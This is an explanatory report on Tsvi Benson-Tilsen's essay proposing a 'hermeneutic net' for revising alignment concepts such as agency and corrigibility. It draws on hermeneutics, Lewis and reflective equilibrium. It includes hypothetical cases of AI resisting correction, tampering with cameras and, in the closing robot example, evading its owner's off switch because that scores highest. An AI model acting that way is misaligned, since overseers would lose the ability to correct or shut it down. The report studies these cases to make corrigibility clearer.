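# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's hermeneutic net for agency

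## Before 2023: the hermeneutic circle and older ways of revising ideas together

*A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023) is an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher who posts online as tsvibt. Benson-Tilsen finished it on 4 September 2023 and crossposted it the following year to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where much of the field's discussion happens. Benson-Tilsen proposes that people trying to make advanced AI safe should analyse all the concepts they depend on, such as "agency", "value" and "goal", in parallel, so that the work on each can help with the rest. Benson-Tilsen calls this a hermeneutic net, after an old idea about how people interpret texts, and describes it as conjectural and untested.

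### The vocabulary of alignment

Alignment is the problem of making an AI that affects the world in ways people would want. Benson-Tilsen has in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Such a system would choose its own means in situations its builders never foresaw, so they cannot specify the right behaviour case by case. They have to understand what in the system determines what it works toward. Ordinary language describes this with words such as "wanting", "valuing", "trying" and "having a goal". It also has the word "agency", roughly the capacity to pursue ends by choosing actions, though what agency amounts to is part of the dispute.

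Decision theory offers something sharper. A utility function U gives every possible outcome a number. An agent with that function picks the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome o is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose a delivery robot scores an intact parcel at 10 and a broken one at 0. If the ramp gives a 90 per cent chance of an intact parcel and the stairs 60 per cent, the ramp has an expected score of 9 and the stairs 6, so the robot takes the ramp. The formula is precise, but it has no term for the possibility that 10 and 0 might be the wrong scores.

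That thought is central to corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept and help with correction by the people responsible for it. Benson-Tilsen quotes a statement of the "hard problem of corrigibility", which asks for an agent that reasons about itself as its programmers would from outside. Such an agent would think that its design is incomplete and may contain errors, and that it is good that somebody is trying to fix them. Benson-Tilsen thinks a utility function recovers only some of what is attractive in that picture.

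Agent foundations is the research programme that looks for a general, often mathematical, theory of agents on which to build alignment. It developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. A post about the programme's culture, *We are confused about agency*, takes its title from a phrase so common there that using it signals membership. People usually give the phrase as a reason to delay AI development until certain mathematical research, particularly in learning theory and decision theory, is further along. They also call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet agree on concepts, problems and methods. The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop.

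A short chain of definitions shows the confusion. An agent is something that acts in pursuit of goals. A goal is a state of affairs that something acts to bring about. An action, as opposed to a mere movement, is something an agent does for the sake of a goal. The chain comes back to "agent" and doesn't help with doubtful cases. For example, a thermostat switches the heater on when the room drops below 20 degrees. Whether 20 degrees is its goal depends on whether switching on the heater is an action, which depends on whether the thermostat is an agent, which depends on whether it has goals.

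Philosophers who specialise in agency run into the same problem. Weissman, in *Agency*, explains the word as signifying purpose, cause and appraisal "in agents who control circumstances and themselves to some degree". Pacherie (2026), in another work called *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. Bringing in the utility function does not remove the circularity either. Benson-Tilsen says that an agent has a particular utility function when it optimises the world so that the world scores highly on that function, but this explanation still uses "agent" and also relies on "optimise".

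### Part and whole, reader and text

Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation, and its best-known doctrine, the hermeneutic circle, began as a remark about reading. To understand a passage properly, a reader needs some idea of the whole work, but can only get that idea from its passages. *What is the hermeneutical circle?* (Grondin, 2016) traces the thought to ancient advice for writers. Plato compared a good speech to a living body whose parts belong together, and later scholars turned this rule for writers into a rule for readers. The German philologist August Boeckh was probably the first to use the phrase "hermeneutic circle", in lectures of 1809.

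Friedrich Schleiermacher, the Protestant theologian who made hermeneutics a general theory of understanding language, saw that "the whole" is not fixed. A poem is part of its author's work and part of a genre, and both are parts of history. Each larger whole can change how the poem is read. Schleiermacher concluded that the task has no end, and he accepted this as a description of what interpreters do.

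Martin Heidegger located the circle in the person interpreting rather than in the text. In section 32 of *Being and Time* (1927), he held that whoever interprets a thing must already have understood it in some way. Someone who picks up a sheet of paper to work out what it is about has already taken it for a letter or a bill. Heidegger divided this prior understanding into the background one already has, the direction from which one looks, and the concepts one is ready to apply. Grondin points out that the passage never mentions wholes and parts. Since nobody can stay out of the circle, Heidegger advised entering it in the right way, by checking one's anticipations against the thing itself instead of taking them from vague intuitions and popular notions.

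Heidegger's student Hans-Georg Gadamer joined the two versions in *Truth and Method* (1960). He describes a reader who projects a meaning for the whole text as soon as the first bit of meaning appears, and who finds that first bit only because he already expects something. The reader revises the projection as he reads on, and may hold rival projections until one of them makes better sense of the text. Gadamer thought that readers mostly do not notice their own expectations, and discover them through the experience of "being pulled up short by the text", when a passage yields no meaning or the wrong one.

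Suppose a story opens with the sentence "By Tuesday she had lost the case." Most readers will expect a courtroom. The second sentence is "The porter at the station had seen nothing", which suggests that the case is a suitcase and the woman is a traveller. The third is "Without the letters inside it, her client would go to prison." So the woman is a lawyer who has lost a suitcase, and the opening line has a second meaning, because losing the suitcase may mean losing the trial. Readers first interpreted "case" through a guess about the whole story. When a later sentence upset that guess, they formed a new one, which changes how they understand the opening line and makes the porter more important than he seemed.

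The same thing happens within single sentences. First Things' *Hermeneutical circle* quotes Gadamer as saying that we have to "construe" a sentence before we try to understand its parts, and that expectations from what came earlier already govern how we construe it.

### The charge of circularity

An argument that assumes its conclusion proves nothing, and interpretation may have the same flaw. If every interpretation starts from what the interpreter already believes, interpreters may never find anything except their own beliefs. Grondin dates this worry to the nineteenth century. Wilhelm Dilthey wanted the humanities to produce results as generally valid as those of the exact sciences, and for him the circle was a real deadlock. Inwood (1998), in *Hermeneutics*, raises the worry about Heidegger's version of the circle too, asking whether it makes interpretations arbitrary, or at least endlessly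 revisable.

The usual reply is that each pass can correct the last, whereas a circular argument ends where it began whatever the evidence. The reader of the story about the case first imagines a courtroom, but ends up imagining a lawyer at a railway station. Gadamer says that unsuitable expectations "come to nothing in being worked out".

This reply is right as far as it goes, but the story also shows how easily a reader can fit new sentences to a wrong guess. A reader who is attached to the courtroom interpretation could get past the second sentence by taking the porter for a witness whose testimony disappointed everyone. Only the words "inside it", one sentence later, make that reading awkward. So the reply holds only if something conflicts with the bad guess and the reader is willing to take the conflict seriously. Grondin doubts that Gadamer ever fully explained how a reader whose understanding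 always rests on prejudice can stay open in this way. Gadamer's suggestions include the discipline of the subject matter, the working assumption that a text makes complete sense, and the passage of time, which he expected to sort fruitful prejudices from misleading ones. Grondin finds the last of these rather optimistic about history.

In *What Kind of Problem is the Hermeneutic Circle?*, Mantzavinos thinks the whole debate rests on mislabelling the problem. Going back and forth between part and whole is a mental process that psychologists can study, not a circular argument or a circular definition. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, for example, tracked readers' eyes and found that they paused longer on an unfamiliar word, then paused again at the end of the phrase that contained it, apparently to fit the meaning together. For Mantzavinos, the back-and-forth is part of forming a hypothesis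 about what a text means, while testing that hypothesis is a separate task with the same difficulties as testing in any science.

That answers the charge against reading quite well, since a guess that began in prejudice can still pass a fair test. It helps much less with the thermostat, because "agent", "goal" and "action" are defined in terms of one another, and Mantzavinos says reading involves no such circle.

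### Defining several terms at once

The American philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to handle circles of definitions. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis (1970) asked how a scientific theory can introduce several new words at once when each gets its meaning from its relations to the others. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) explained his answer with a detective story and applied it to the mind.

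A detective tells the people gathered in a drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The audience has never heard these names before, but understands them as names for whichever three people the story is true of. When the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other trio, the audience learns who X, Y and Z are.

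Belief and desire can get the same treatment. They are a good test, because it is notoriously hard to pin down one without the other. A man who takes an umbrella shows that he believes it will rain only if he wants to stay dry. (Donald Davidson made the general point, which Ruben quotes in a comment on Mantzavinos's chapter: nobody can sensibly attribute one such state to a person without a workable theory of the person's beliefs, desires, intentions and decisions together.) Lewis's procedure is to collect the platitudes that everybody accepts about the two states, and then to replace the words "belief" and "desire" by the variables x and y. A toy version might run:

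- Rain falling before a person's open eyes tends to cause x towards the proposition that it is raining.
- Going without food tends to cause y towards eating.
- A person who has y towards some result, and x towards the proposition that a certain movement will produce it, tends to make that movement.

Call the conjunction of all these T(x, y). The theory then amounts to the statement that exactly one pair of states fits:

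∃a ∃b ∀x ∀y [ T(x, y) ↔ (x = a and y = b) ]

In words, exactly one ordered pair of states (a, b) satisfies T. "Belief" names a and "desire" names b. Each definition mentions the other state only as a variable, so neither word appears in the definition of the other and the definitions are no longer circular.

The drawback is that the remaining vocabulary (rain, food, movement, cause) must already be clear. Lewis makes the point in a footnote about colours. It might be correct to define red as the property that causes sensations of red, and also correct to define sensations of red as the ones that red things cause. There is nothing wrong with having both definitions, but nobody could learn both terms from them alone. Similarly, each definition in the chain from agent to goal to action and back may be correct, yet the chain may be useless to anyone who does not already know what one of the words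 means.

Lewis also held that if no pair satisfies T, the terms name nothing, as "phlogiston" names nothing now that chemists have given up the theory that introduced it. He says the same when two different pairs satisfy T, because there is then no principled way to choose between them. He relaxed this for theories with small mistakes, where a near fit is enough. For the mental platitudes, it is enough that most of them hold. But he still wrote that mental terms "stand or fall together".

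So the method needs a theory that is already worth keeping. It settles what the words of a good theory refer to, but when the theory is bad, the result is only that the words refer to nothing, and the method gives no way to find better ones. Benson-Tilsen starts from a situation where the sentences that ought to fix the meaning of "agent" or "corrigible" are not quite right, because they are made out of the concepts that need replacing.

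### Adjusting both sides

Reflective equilibrium comes closer to that position, because it treats nothing as fixed. Nelson Goodman described the procedure for rules of inference in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People drop a rule when it licenses an inference they refuse to accept, and they drop an inference when it breaks a rule they refuse to change. Goodman admitted that this is circular, since rules and inferences justify each other, but he called the circle virtuous. John Rawls named the procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and applied it to moral principles and judgements about cases.

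For instance, somebody might believe that lying is always wrong, but also be sure that it is right to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. They might amend the principle to allow lies that prevent harm, but it would then permit a doctor to deceive a frightened patient. If that seems wrong, they have to either change the principle again or, if they find it more convincing than their reaction, give up the reaction. The process stops, for the time being, when their principles and judgments no longer conflict.

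A long-standing objection to reflective equilibrium is that it could settle on any coherent set of judgements. Richard Brandt, a utilitarian critic of Rawls, argued that making judgements cohere adds nothing to their credibility unless some of them were credible to begin with. The hermeneutic circle raises the same worry, and here too some of the judgements must be able to resist revision. In the example about lying, the principle and the verdicts change while "lie" and "harm" keep roughly the same meanings. For agency, Benson-Tilsen expects the meanings of the corresponding words to change as well, several of them together.

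### What the essay takes from hermeneutics

Benson-Tilsen names no hermeneutic philosopher in the essay and does not mention Lewis, Goodman or Rawls. Their ideas are parallels, and nothing in the essay shows that they were influences. In the few short paragraphs that explain the name, Benson-Tilsen describes a hermeneutic circle between text and context, in which "newly understanding the text changes the context" and the new context changes how one understands the text. This is recognisably Schleiermacher's circle, with "context" in place of the whole.

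The essay gives a more unusual account of interpretation itself, suggesting that to interpret something is to take new structure into one's own mind and become more capable by means of it. Translation can involve this too. When a message contains an idea that the hearer has no place for yet, most of the work of translating it is coming to have the idea. Benson-Tilsen's main example is people interpreting themselves. Humans are the best available examples of mind and agency to study, and they already have ideas, mostly inexplicit, about what they are. On this view, making those ideas explicit is like receiving a message from oneself, and people who interpret themselves as coherent become somewhat more coherent by doing so.

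Interpreting one's own idea of agency is a harder case than Gadamer's. His reader has a text that somebody else wrote, and its words stay the same whether or not the reader likes them. People who interpret their own idea of agency supply both the text and the expectations, so it is less obvious what will show them that their expectations are wrong.

The word "net" stands for a structure that spans many concepts and might catch confusions. It also refers to Indra's net, an infinite net with a jewel at every knot that reflects all the other jewels. Benson-Tilsen also lists alternative names, including "hermeneutic spiral", for the upward motion, and "hermeneutic load-distribution", after the way a building spreads its weight so that no single beam carries all of it.

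## 2023: why alignment concepts resist repair one at a time

Five months before the essay on the hermeneutic net, Benson-Tilsen finished *Fundamental question* (9 April 2023), a post on the question of what determines a mind's effects on the world. Anyone who wants to build a powerful mind and choose its effects needs an answer. Benson-Tilsen calls the question slippery, meaning that people tend to swap it for a similar, easier one without noticing. For instance, if an important matter involves three things, someone will analyse two of them in detail and claim to have settled the whole matter.

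Much of the post consists of plausible answers and the reasons they fail. One answer is that a mind's parts and surroundings determine its effects. That is true, but it is like answering "Why did you move your hand like that?" with a list of the neurons that fired, when the person wanted an answer like "I was trying to make a snapping noise". Another answer is to run the mind, look at what it does, and adjust it until the effects are right. But nobody can check every case even for a list-sorting program. Benson-Tilsen therefore looks for an element within the mind that, if changed, would change the mind's final effects. It should be small compared with the whole mind, and people should be able to work with it and know that the effects depend on it. Benson-Tilsen grants that there may be no such element.

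### Taking "values" apart

In June 2023, in *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, Benson-Tilsen decided that the April post had lost its grip on its own question. It had looked for a "rudder", a part that an outsider could turn to steer the mind. A utility function is a rudder for the idealised agent of decision theory. But talk of putting a goal into an agent assumes that the agent already has a slot where a goal would fit and work as a goal. Benson-Tilsen now wanted to know what a mind must have before anything in it can determine its ultimate effects, and coined three words from Greek roots:

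- A telopheme ("goal-sayer") is the element that specifies which ultimate effects the mind will have.
- A telophore ("goal-bearer") is the smallest set of elements that is enough to make the telopheme do this.
- A telotect ("goal-maker") is everything that builds the telophore and writes the telopheme.

The delivery robot's scores for intact and broken parcels are its telopheme. The telophore includes the robot's ability to predict which route will keep the parcel intact and the procedure that picks the route with the highest expected score. Without these, the scores would be, in Benson-Tilsen's phrase, "just an inscription on a box". The telotect includes the engineers who built the robot and chose the scores. The new words distinguish what the robot aims at, what makes it an aim, and how the robot came to have it, any of which people might loosely call "the robot's values".

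The telophore can be much smaller than the whole mind. To know that the robot will pursue its scores, one has to know that its predictions are accurate, but one doesn't have to know every street on its map. The telophore can also extend beyond the mind. If a person can rewrite a mind at will, any explanation of why its goal persists has to include the fact that the person has left it alone.

In a reply to a comment about democracy, Benson-Tilsen conceded that the concepts as laid out "don't really work", because people value processes and mental qualities as well as outcomes. Someone who cares about deciding things democratically values a way of making decisions, so the aim overlaps with the means of carrying it out. Benson-Tilsen had tried to repair the concept of "values" by dividing it up, but the division depended on an idea of what can be valued that also needed repair.

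### The hard problem of corrigibility

Benson-Tilsen generalises the difficulty in the September essay, arguing that every promising route to aligning an AGI starts from a pretheoretical concept, one that people use intuitively and in ordinary words before anyone has made it precise. The main example is the hard problem of corrigibility. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction. As *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

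The wording that Benson-Tilsen quotes comes from Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, a page on a reference site about mathematics and alignment. The page also explains why the obvious formal version fails. That version makes the agent uncertain about its own utility function. If the agent gives each candidate function Uᵢ a probability P(Uᵢ), it scores an action a by

Σᵢ P(Uᵢ) × EUᵢ(a)

and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the delivery robot is 70 per cent sure that its owner cares only about intact parcels and 30 per cent sure that she cares only about speed. It works out the weighted total for each route and sets off. Its doubt may have changed the route, but it has given the robot no reason to let anyone stop it. Telling the agent that its programmers know the right function doesn't help either. A sufficiently powerful agent would extract the information from them,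 in Arbital's example by taking them apart molecule by molecule, and then go ahead as before. The programmers wanted the agent to doubt the formula itself, in a sense that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

An Arbital passage expresses the hope that corrigibility has a simple core, which would be the same if aliens were building the AI. Benson-Tilsen finds the passage compelling, but points out that it uses words such as "error", "correct" and "good thing", which rely on intuitions about what humans want. A utility function recovers only part of what made the idea attractive, and the other technical substitutes recover only a different part.

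Formal work since 2015 gives this claim considerable support. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, repeats the original requirements for a corrigible agent: it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Thorstad then addresses only shutdown. An early proposal called utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward when it is told to shut down, so that it has nothing to gain by interfering. *Human Control* (2023) points out that such an agent still need not look after equipment that matters only during shutdown, or avoid creating other agents that resist correction.

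Nayebi (2025) gets further in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. No single reward signal satisfies all five of Nayebi's corrigibility requirements across environments with an off switch, a way for the agent to tamper with its own reward, and disasters that the reward mistakenly scores as good. Nayebi instead ranks five utilities: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. In a one-round game, the assistant can act, wait for the human, or shut itself off. The top utility gives +1 for waiting and −1 for the other two moves, and its weight is so large that no gain on the task can outweigh it. An assistant that maximises the weighted sum therefore always waits.

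That weighted sum is still a utility function, so a utility function can recover much of the list if it scores the agent's conduct as well as what happens in the world. But Nayebi's assistant waits because waiting scores highest. It doesn't need to suspect that the scoring is wrong, and the passage on Arbital centered on that suspicion.

### How the honest AI got lost

Benson-Tilsen uses a fictional dialogue to show how a promising idea can disappear during research. Ḥaḥam (Hebrew for "wise") wants to align an AI by making it honest, and Rasha ("wicked") raises objections. Ḥaḥam would ask the AI what its plans will lead to and reject any plan with results people wouldn't like. Rasha replies that unless something already points the AI towards good plans, this test will reject all of them, and the AI will be aligned only in the sense that a sponge is. Ḥaḥam then suggests asking the AI what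 it is trying to do and correcting that. When Rasha asks how to make an AI honest in the first place, Ḥaḥam describes training a second system, a reporter, to find where the AI stores particular facts and read them off.

Rasha objects that researchers can train the reporter only on facts they can check, such as where the cheese is in a maze, and not on things they can't check, including ideas that no human has had. Ḥaḥam hopes that honesty is simple enough for the reporter to carry over to new cases. But people might not understand even an honest reporter. For example, a grandmaster may move a piece to weaken a chain of pawns. A teacher can give a beginner a long list of which pawn defends which, but this amounts to teaching the beginner what a pawn chain is. Training an AI against such a reporter is also risky, because the training may favour thoughts that the reporter fails to recognise.

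Benson-Tilsen thinks honesty seemed promising because it covers the whole mind. An honest speaker reports from the same point of view from which it plans, so its reports reveal whatever directs its plans. This presupposes a mind unified enough to always act as if a proposition were true or always act as if it were false. A separate reporter trained on checkable facts doesn't cover the whole mind, and Ḥaḥam, while working on the reporter, has lost track of what honesty was for.

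The reporter has a counterpart in real research. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that looks for actions with attractive predictions. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, and the problem is to get the model to report what it "knows" about the tampering. Benson-Tilsen says Christiano, Cotra and Xu seem perfectly aware that the concepts are problematic, so Ḥaḥam doesn't represent them.

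Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since given the problem a formal statement. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if the agent's own model A makes y at least as probable as any alternative ŷ, given what the agent observes:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations)

They prove that training can go wrong even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during it. Suppose an AI learns to label code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's labels. It may learn which code is correct, or which code the engineer would pass. Both give the same labels until the AI meets a bug that the engineer can't find. Training that has no way to prefer one equally capable agent over another may produce either.

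This is Rasha's point about the cheese, with a proof. It also shows the value of formalising part of a concept, since researchers can learn from the proof that they need something besides feedback on behaviour, perhaps a look at the system's internals. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which leaves out the problem of the chess beginner. They also assume that the agent has a single model of the world, which is close to the unity that Ḥaḥam's hope depended on.

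Other researchers have tried to keep the whole-mind idea without making the honest system an agent. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that only estimates how probable statements are. Its training data separate "someone claimed x" from "x". By "honest" they mean, among other things, that an answer's possible effects do not influence it. The system needs no separate reporter to interpret it, and they intend it to have no aims to conceal. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about the training and about how rare such predictors are. So far they have specified requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no algorithm.

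### Three ways of carrying on

Benson-Tilsen lists three usual responses to a promising but unclear concept. One is to keep using it as it is. This leaves it flexible enough to cover everything people hoped it would, but Ḥaḥam's case suggests that the word alone won't keep research on course. turntrout argues in *Danger of suggestive terminology* that loaded words also distort the thinking of those who use them, and recommends replacing them in one's private thoughts, for instance by thinking "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations" instead of "optimal". This method handles one term at a time, and works only as well as the words in the replacement.

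People can also formalise part of the concept, as Thorstad does with shutdown. They can then analyse and build on the result, but someone has to remember the part they left out.

People can also discard the concept. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is right for "anger", because nobody was going to align an AI by making sure it never felt angry. With other concepts, people lose the approach that the concept had suggested. *Dirty concepts in AI alignment discourses and some guesses* likewise warns against giving up "agency", and describes an alternative that Gomez-Lavin proposed for "working memory" in cognitive science. He would search the research literature and catalogue the definitions in use, without forcing everyone to adopt one. The catalogue should help people notice when they are using a term differently, but it can't supply a meaning that nobody has thought of yet.

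Benson-Tilsen suspects that discarding the word "wanting" and its relatives, such as "goal" and "trying", would not remove the confusion around them. On this view, an extremely useful AI will choose actions for their results, and something will determine which results it works towards. Researchers who refuse to talk about wanting still have to deal with that something. Benson-Tilsen compares their situation to Greenspun's tenth rule, a programmers' joke that every sufficiently complicated program in C or Fortran contains a slow, bug-ridden version of half of the programming language Common Lisp. Lisp has facilities that large programs tend to need, so programmers who avoid it end up rebuilding them badly. Similarly, researchers who avoid "wanting" would end up with a worse concept that plays the same role under a more innocent name.

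Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that they intend to be useful without wanting anything. They put any agency the system needs into separate code, and a guardrail withholds answers when the predicted risk of harm is too high. The predictor looks like a counterexample, but somebody still has to decide what the separate code should pursue and what counts as harm. Specifying particular harms is easier than specifying everything people want, though, so the question of ends may be unavoidable and still become more manageable. The comparison with Lisp leaves out this possibility.

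### Why one repair calls for others

Suppose a researcher sets out to repair "corrigible". According to one statement in Benson-Tilsen's essay, an agent is corrigible when it believes that it is flawed and that its procedures for correcting its flaws are flawed too. To develop this statement, the researcher has to ask what a flaw is. If it is a failure to serve a purpose, the next question is whether the purpose is the agent's or the programmers'. Answering that requires a better account of purposes and of the boundary between the agent and its programmers. These concepts need repair at least as much as "corrigible" does, and each leads to others. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the jewels of Indra's net, and says that what starts as careful analysis ends in gridlock. But Benson-Tilsen also says that relatively few of the connections are essential. If so, a researcher might be able to repair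 a small cluster of concepts without repairing the rest.

A missing concept is also hard to notice, because people stretch existing concepts to cover the gap. Benson-Tilsen's example comes from Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. The million is there only if she predicted that the player would take the closed box alone. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects, the player should take both boxes, since their contents are already fixed. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, players who take only the closed box average $990,000, compared with $11,000 for those who take both.

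A common reaction is to find this odd and move on, to add a special exception, or to call the problem impossible. Benson-Tilsen speculates that timeless decision theory grew out of taking the oddity seriously. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in the predictor's model of the agent, so it takes one box. Benson-Tilsen compares the usual reaction to soldiers who stop partway up a mountain, once they are higher than their neighbours, and dig trenches facing downhill. The story shows how a gap could stay hidden, but it also shows people finding the gap by ordinary means, starting from a puzzle about a single concept.

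The last obstacle is that inquiry keeps falling back on existing concepts. If people put every question about values in terms of the ordinary idea of values, their answers will all miss whatever that idea leaves out. Benson-Tilsen thinks that some improvements therefore require several changes at once. Suppose two concepts together have a usefulness of 5. Revising only the first lowers it to 3, revising only the second lowers it to 2, and revising both raises it to 9. A researcher who makes one change at a time, and keeps only the changes that help, will stay at 5. Benson-Tilsen calls such a region of worse schemes a valley, and compares crossing it to a climbing move in which the climber lets go with most limbs and has to catch several holds at once.

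Those numbers are invented, and the essay does not show that alignment concepts behave this way. Benson-Tilsen presents the valleys as a conjecture. The essay grants that science and mathematics work, because their questions make people come to terms with something other than their own ideas, and that in the long run perhaps no inquiry needs a leap. It contains no worked example of a valley. Benson-Tilsen explains that an example could come only from a long inquiry that had gone around the valley step by step, and would be hard to convey to anyone else. That may well be true, but then any example Benson-Tilsen could offer would be one in which single steps were enough.

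Benson-Tilsen also contrasts evolution, which accumulates isolated tweaks, with a designer who makes several changes at once. But a researcher, unlike an organism, doesn't have to survive with half of a useful change. The researcher can keep a half-revised concept in a notebook, use the old one for everyday work, and try the second revision next year. Needing several changes at once stops researchers only if they abandon ideas that don't produce results soon. Benson-Tilsen believes they do, and that inquiries needing many simultaneous steps go unpursued. If researchers can get around the problem, it still matters how long they take, and Benson-Tilsen later argued that ordinary research is too slow.

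## September 2023: how the hermeneutic net is meant to work

The hermeneutic net is Benson-Tilsen's attempt to speed up this work by preparing all the relevant concepts before settling any of them. Benson-Tilsen calls this a brute-force approach and the first obvious thing to try.

### The words and the demands on them

Benson-Tilsen lists 104 words in 15 groups. One group contains "agency", "optimization", "capability", "strategy" and "skill", and another contains "identity", "self" and "boundary". The longest group has 14 entries about wanting, from "care" and "goal" to "utility function". One of the shortest consists of "flaw", "error" and "correction". The list also includes general words such as "time", "cause" and "probability", because people use them to describe what an aligned AI should be like. It omits "corrigibility" but includes most of the words people use to explain it.

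A criterion is a demand that a revised concept must meet. All the criteria derive from a single overarching one, that people who think with the new concepts should be able to build an aligned AGI. Nobody can check a concept against that directly, so Benson-Tilsen describes five more specific kinds:

- A concept may have to play a role in a proposition. One example is "a corrigible agent doesn't optimize to deceive the operators". "Corrigible" needs a meaning that makes this true, and "optimize", "deceive" and "operators" need meanings under which such an agent really doesn't trick anybody.
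- It may be a foundation for another concept, or rest on one. If optimisation means controlling the world so that it ends up in a small set of possible states, then "optimisation" rests on "world", "control" and "possible". The demands on it pass down to them. An agent could trick people who inspect its internals by changing how it thinks, so "world" has to include the agent's own thinking.
- It may have to perform a task. A programmer who wants to display a rotating object needs an idea of rotation that a computer can use, such as the rule that moves each point (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).
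- It should have the general merits of a good concept, such as simplicity and precision. Benson-Tilsen's example of a clumsy one defines "values" as a scoring function for possible worlds, and also something about how to resolve ambiguities in scoring functions.
- It should capture the intuitions that people started with and describe the known examples well.

### Preparing one concept for the next

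Working on the 104 words "at once" means taking them in turn and leaving each one prepared rather than finished. In Benson-Tilsen's example, the researcher starts with "action", works on it until it is as ready for later use as reasonable effort can make it, even if it is still far from clear, and then goes on to "decision".

Suppose the notes on "action" include a chess move, a sneeze, and a driver who brakes before she has consciously seen the child in the road. The researcher then considers one of Benson-Tilsen's propositions, that a decision is when an agent selects an action. The researcher can test this against the driver, whose braking looks like an action, though it is doubtful that she selected it. Either "select" has to cover trained reflexes, or some actions are not decisions. Without the notes, the researcher would have to interrupt this work to investigate "action", which would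 raise new questions.

There is no test for when a concept is prepared enough. The researcher has to guess what later inquiries will need, and may find that the notes on "action", for instance, lack a necessary example.

### "Flaw", step by step

The short form of the method analyses a concept X through three questions: what X is, why one wants to talk about it, and how one can best talk, with or without X, given those reasons. The long form has five steps. Benson-Tilsen does not take any concept through all five, so the analysis of "flaw" that follows was invented for this report as an illustration.

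The researcher starts with a promising idea and picks a concept in it that could make the idea more promising or defeat it. Here the idea is the earlier statement that a corrigible agent believes that it and its ways of correcting itself are flawed. "Flaw" is a good concept to pick because whether the idea works depends on what sort of flaw the agent believes in. If the agent can find and fix the flaw alone, it may have no reason to let anyone else interfere.

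The next step is unpacking, in which the researcher collects clear examples of the concept, clear counterexamples, near misses, and cases where it is uncertain whether the question even makes sense. They also look for the concept's intuitive "cores", formal versions of it, and examples that separate these from one another. For instance, the delivery robot scores an intact parcel at 10. If a smudged camera makes it think the ramp is blocked, it takes the stairs, with an expected score of 6 instead of 9, which is a clear flaw. Lightning striking the parcel on the ramp is bad luck rather than a flaw. If the robot misses a better route because it had only a second to plan, that is a borderline case.

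Now suppose there is also a garden path, where the chance of an intact parcel is 95 per cent, and the owner's cat sleeps on it. The robot has a 20 per cent chance of hurting the cat, which the owner would count as a loss of 100. Nobody put the cat into the robot's scores. Following the notation in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, let U be the AI's actual utility function and V the one its makers intended. For either function W, and with accurate probabilities, an action a falls short of the best available action by

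max_b EU_W(b) − EU_W(a)

The garden path is worth 9.5 by U and the ramp 9, so a robot that takes the path has a shortfall of 0. By V, the path is worth 9.5 − 20 = −10.5, and the shortfall is 19.5. The cat example therefore separates two cores of "flaw", failing by one's own standard and departing from what one's makers meant.

In the third step, the researcher gathers the criteria by asking which concepts "flaw" depends on, which depend on it, what true propositions contain it, and where those propositions conflict. For instance, it seems true that an agent that discovers a flaw in itself has a reason to fix it. It also seems true that an agent can have a flaw that it has no reason of its own to mind. The smudged camera fits only the first proposition, and the cat fits only the second.

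In this step, the researcher also asks whether anyone can do without X. Benson-Tilsen added this question after Mateusz Bagiński, another alignment researcher, pointed out that analysing a concept may bias a thinker towards keeping it. After a month of focusing on "flaw", for example, the researcher may have adjusted the neighbouring concepts to suit it. So the researcher might try replacing "flaw" with "whatever the operators would change". That avoids talk of standards and intentions, but an operator who has been tricked may want to change the wrong thing, and the researcher needs something like "flaw" to say that the change would be wrong.

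The fourth step is to generate new concepts, or as Benson-Tilsen puts it, "Make concepts, somehow". One suggestion is to redescribe the same thought many times, banning the words used before. Another is to write out a long concrete situation, then try to compress it. The chess beginner from the dialogue could compress the long list of pawns into the idea of a pawn chain this way. A useful new concept deserves a new word, but the word can also come first, as a placeholder for an idea that somebody is still learning. The two cores of "flaw" could be called a "lapse", meaning a failure by the agent's own standard, and a "departure", meaning a difference from what its makers meant.

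Then the researcher goes round the hermeneutic circle, restating the propositions and examples with the new concepts to see what else has to change. In terms of "lapse", a corrigible agent believes that it fails by its own standard and that its methods for fixing such failures are faulty. One kind of lapse is not knowing exactly what one's own standard is. Suppose the robot is unsure whether its real standard rewards intact parcels or speed, but believes its owner knows, and she reaches for the off switch. If the robot carries on with a compromise, it expects to score 4 by the right standard, whichever that is. If it lets her switch it off and deliver the parcels herself, it expects 7. If it keeps out of her reach, watches her until it has learned the standard, and then delivers the parcels, it expects 9.

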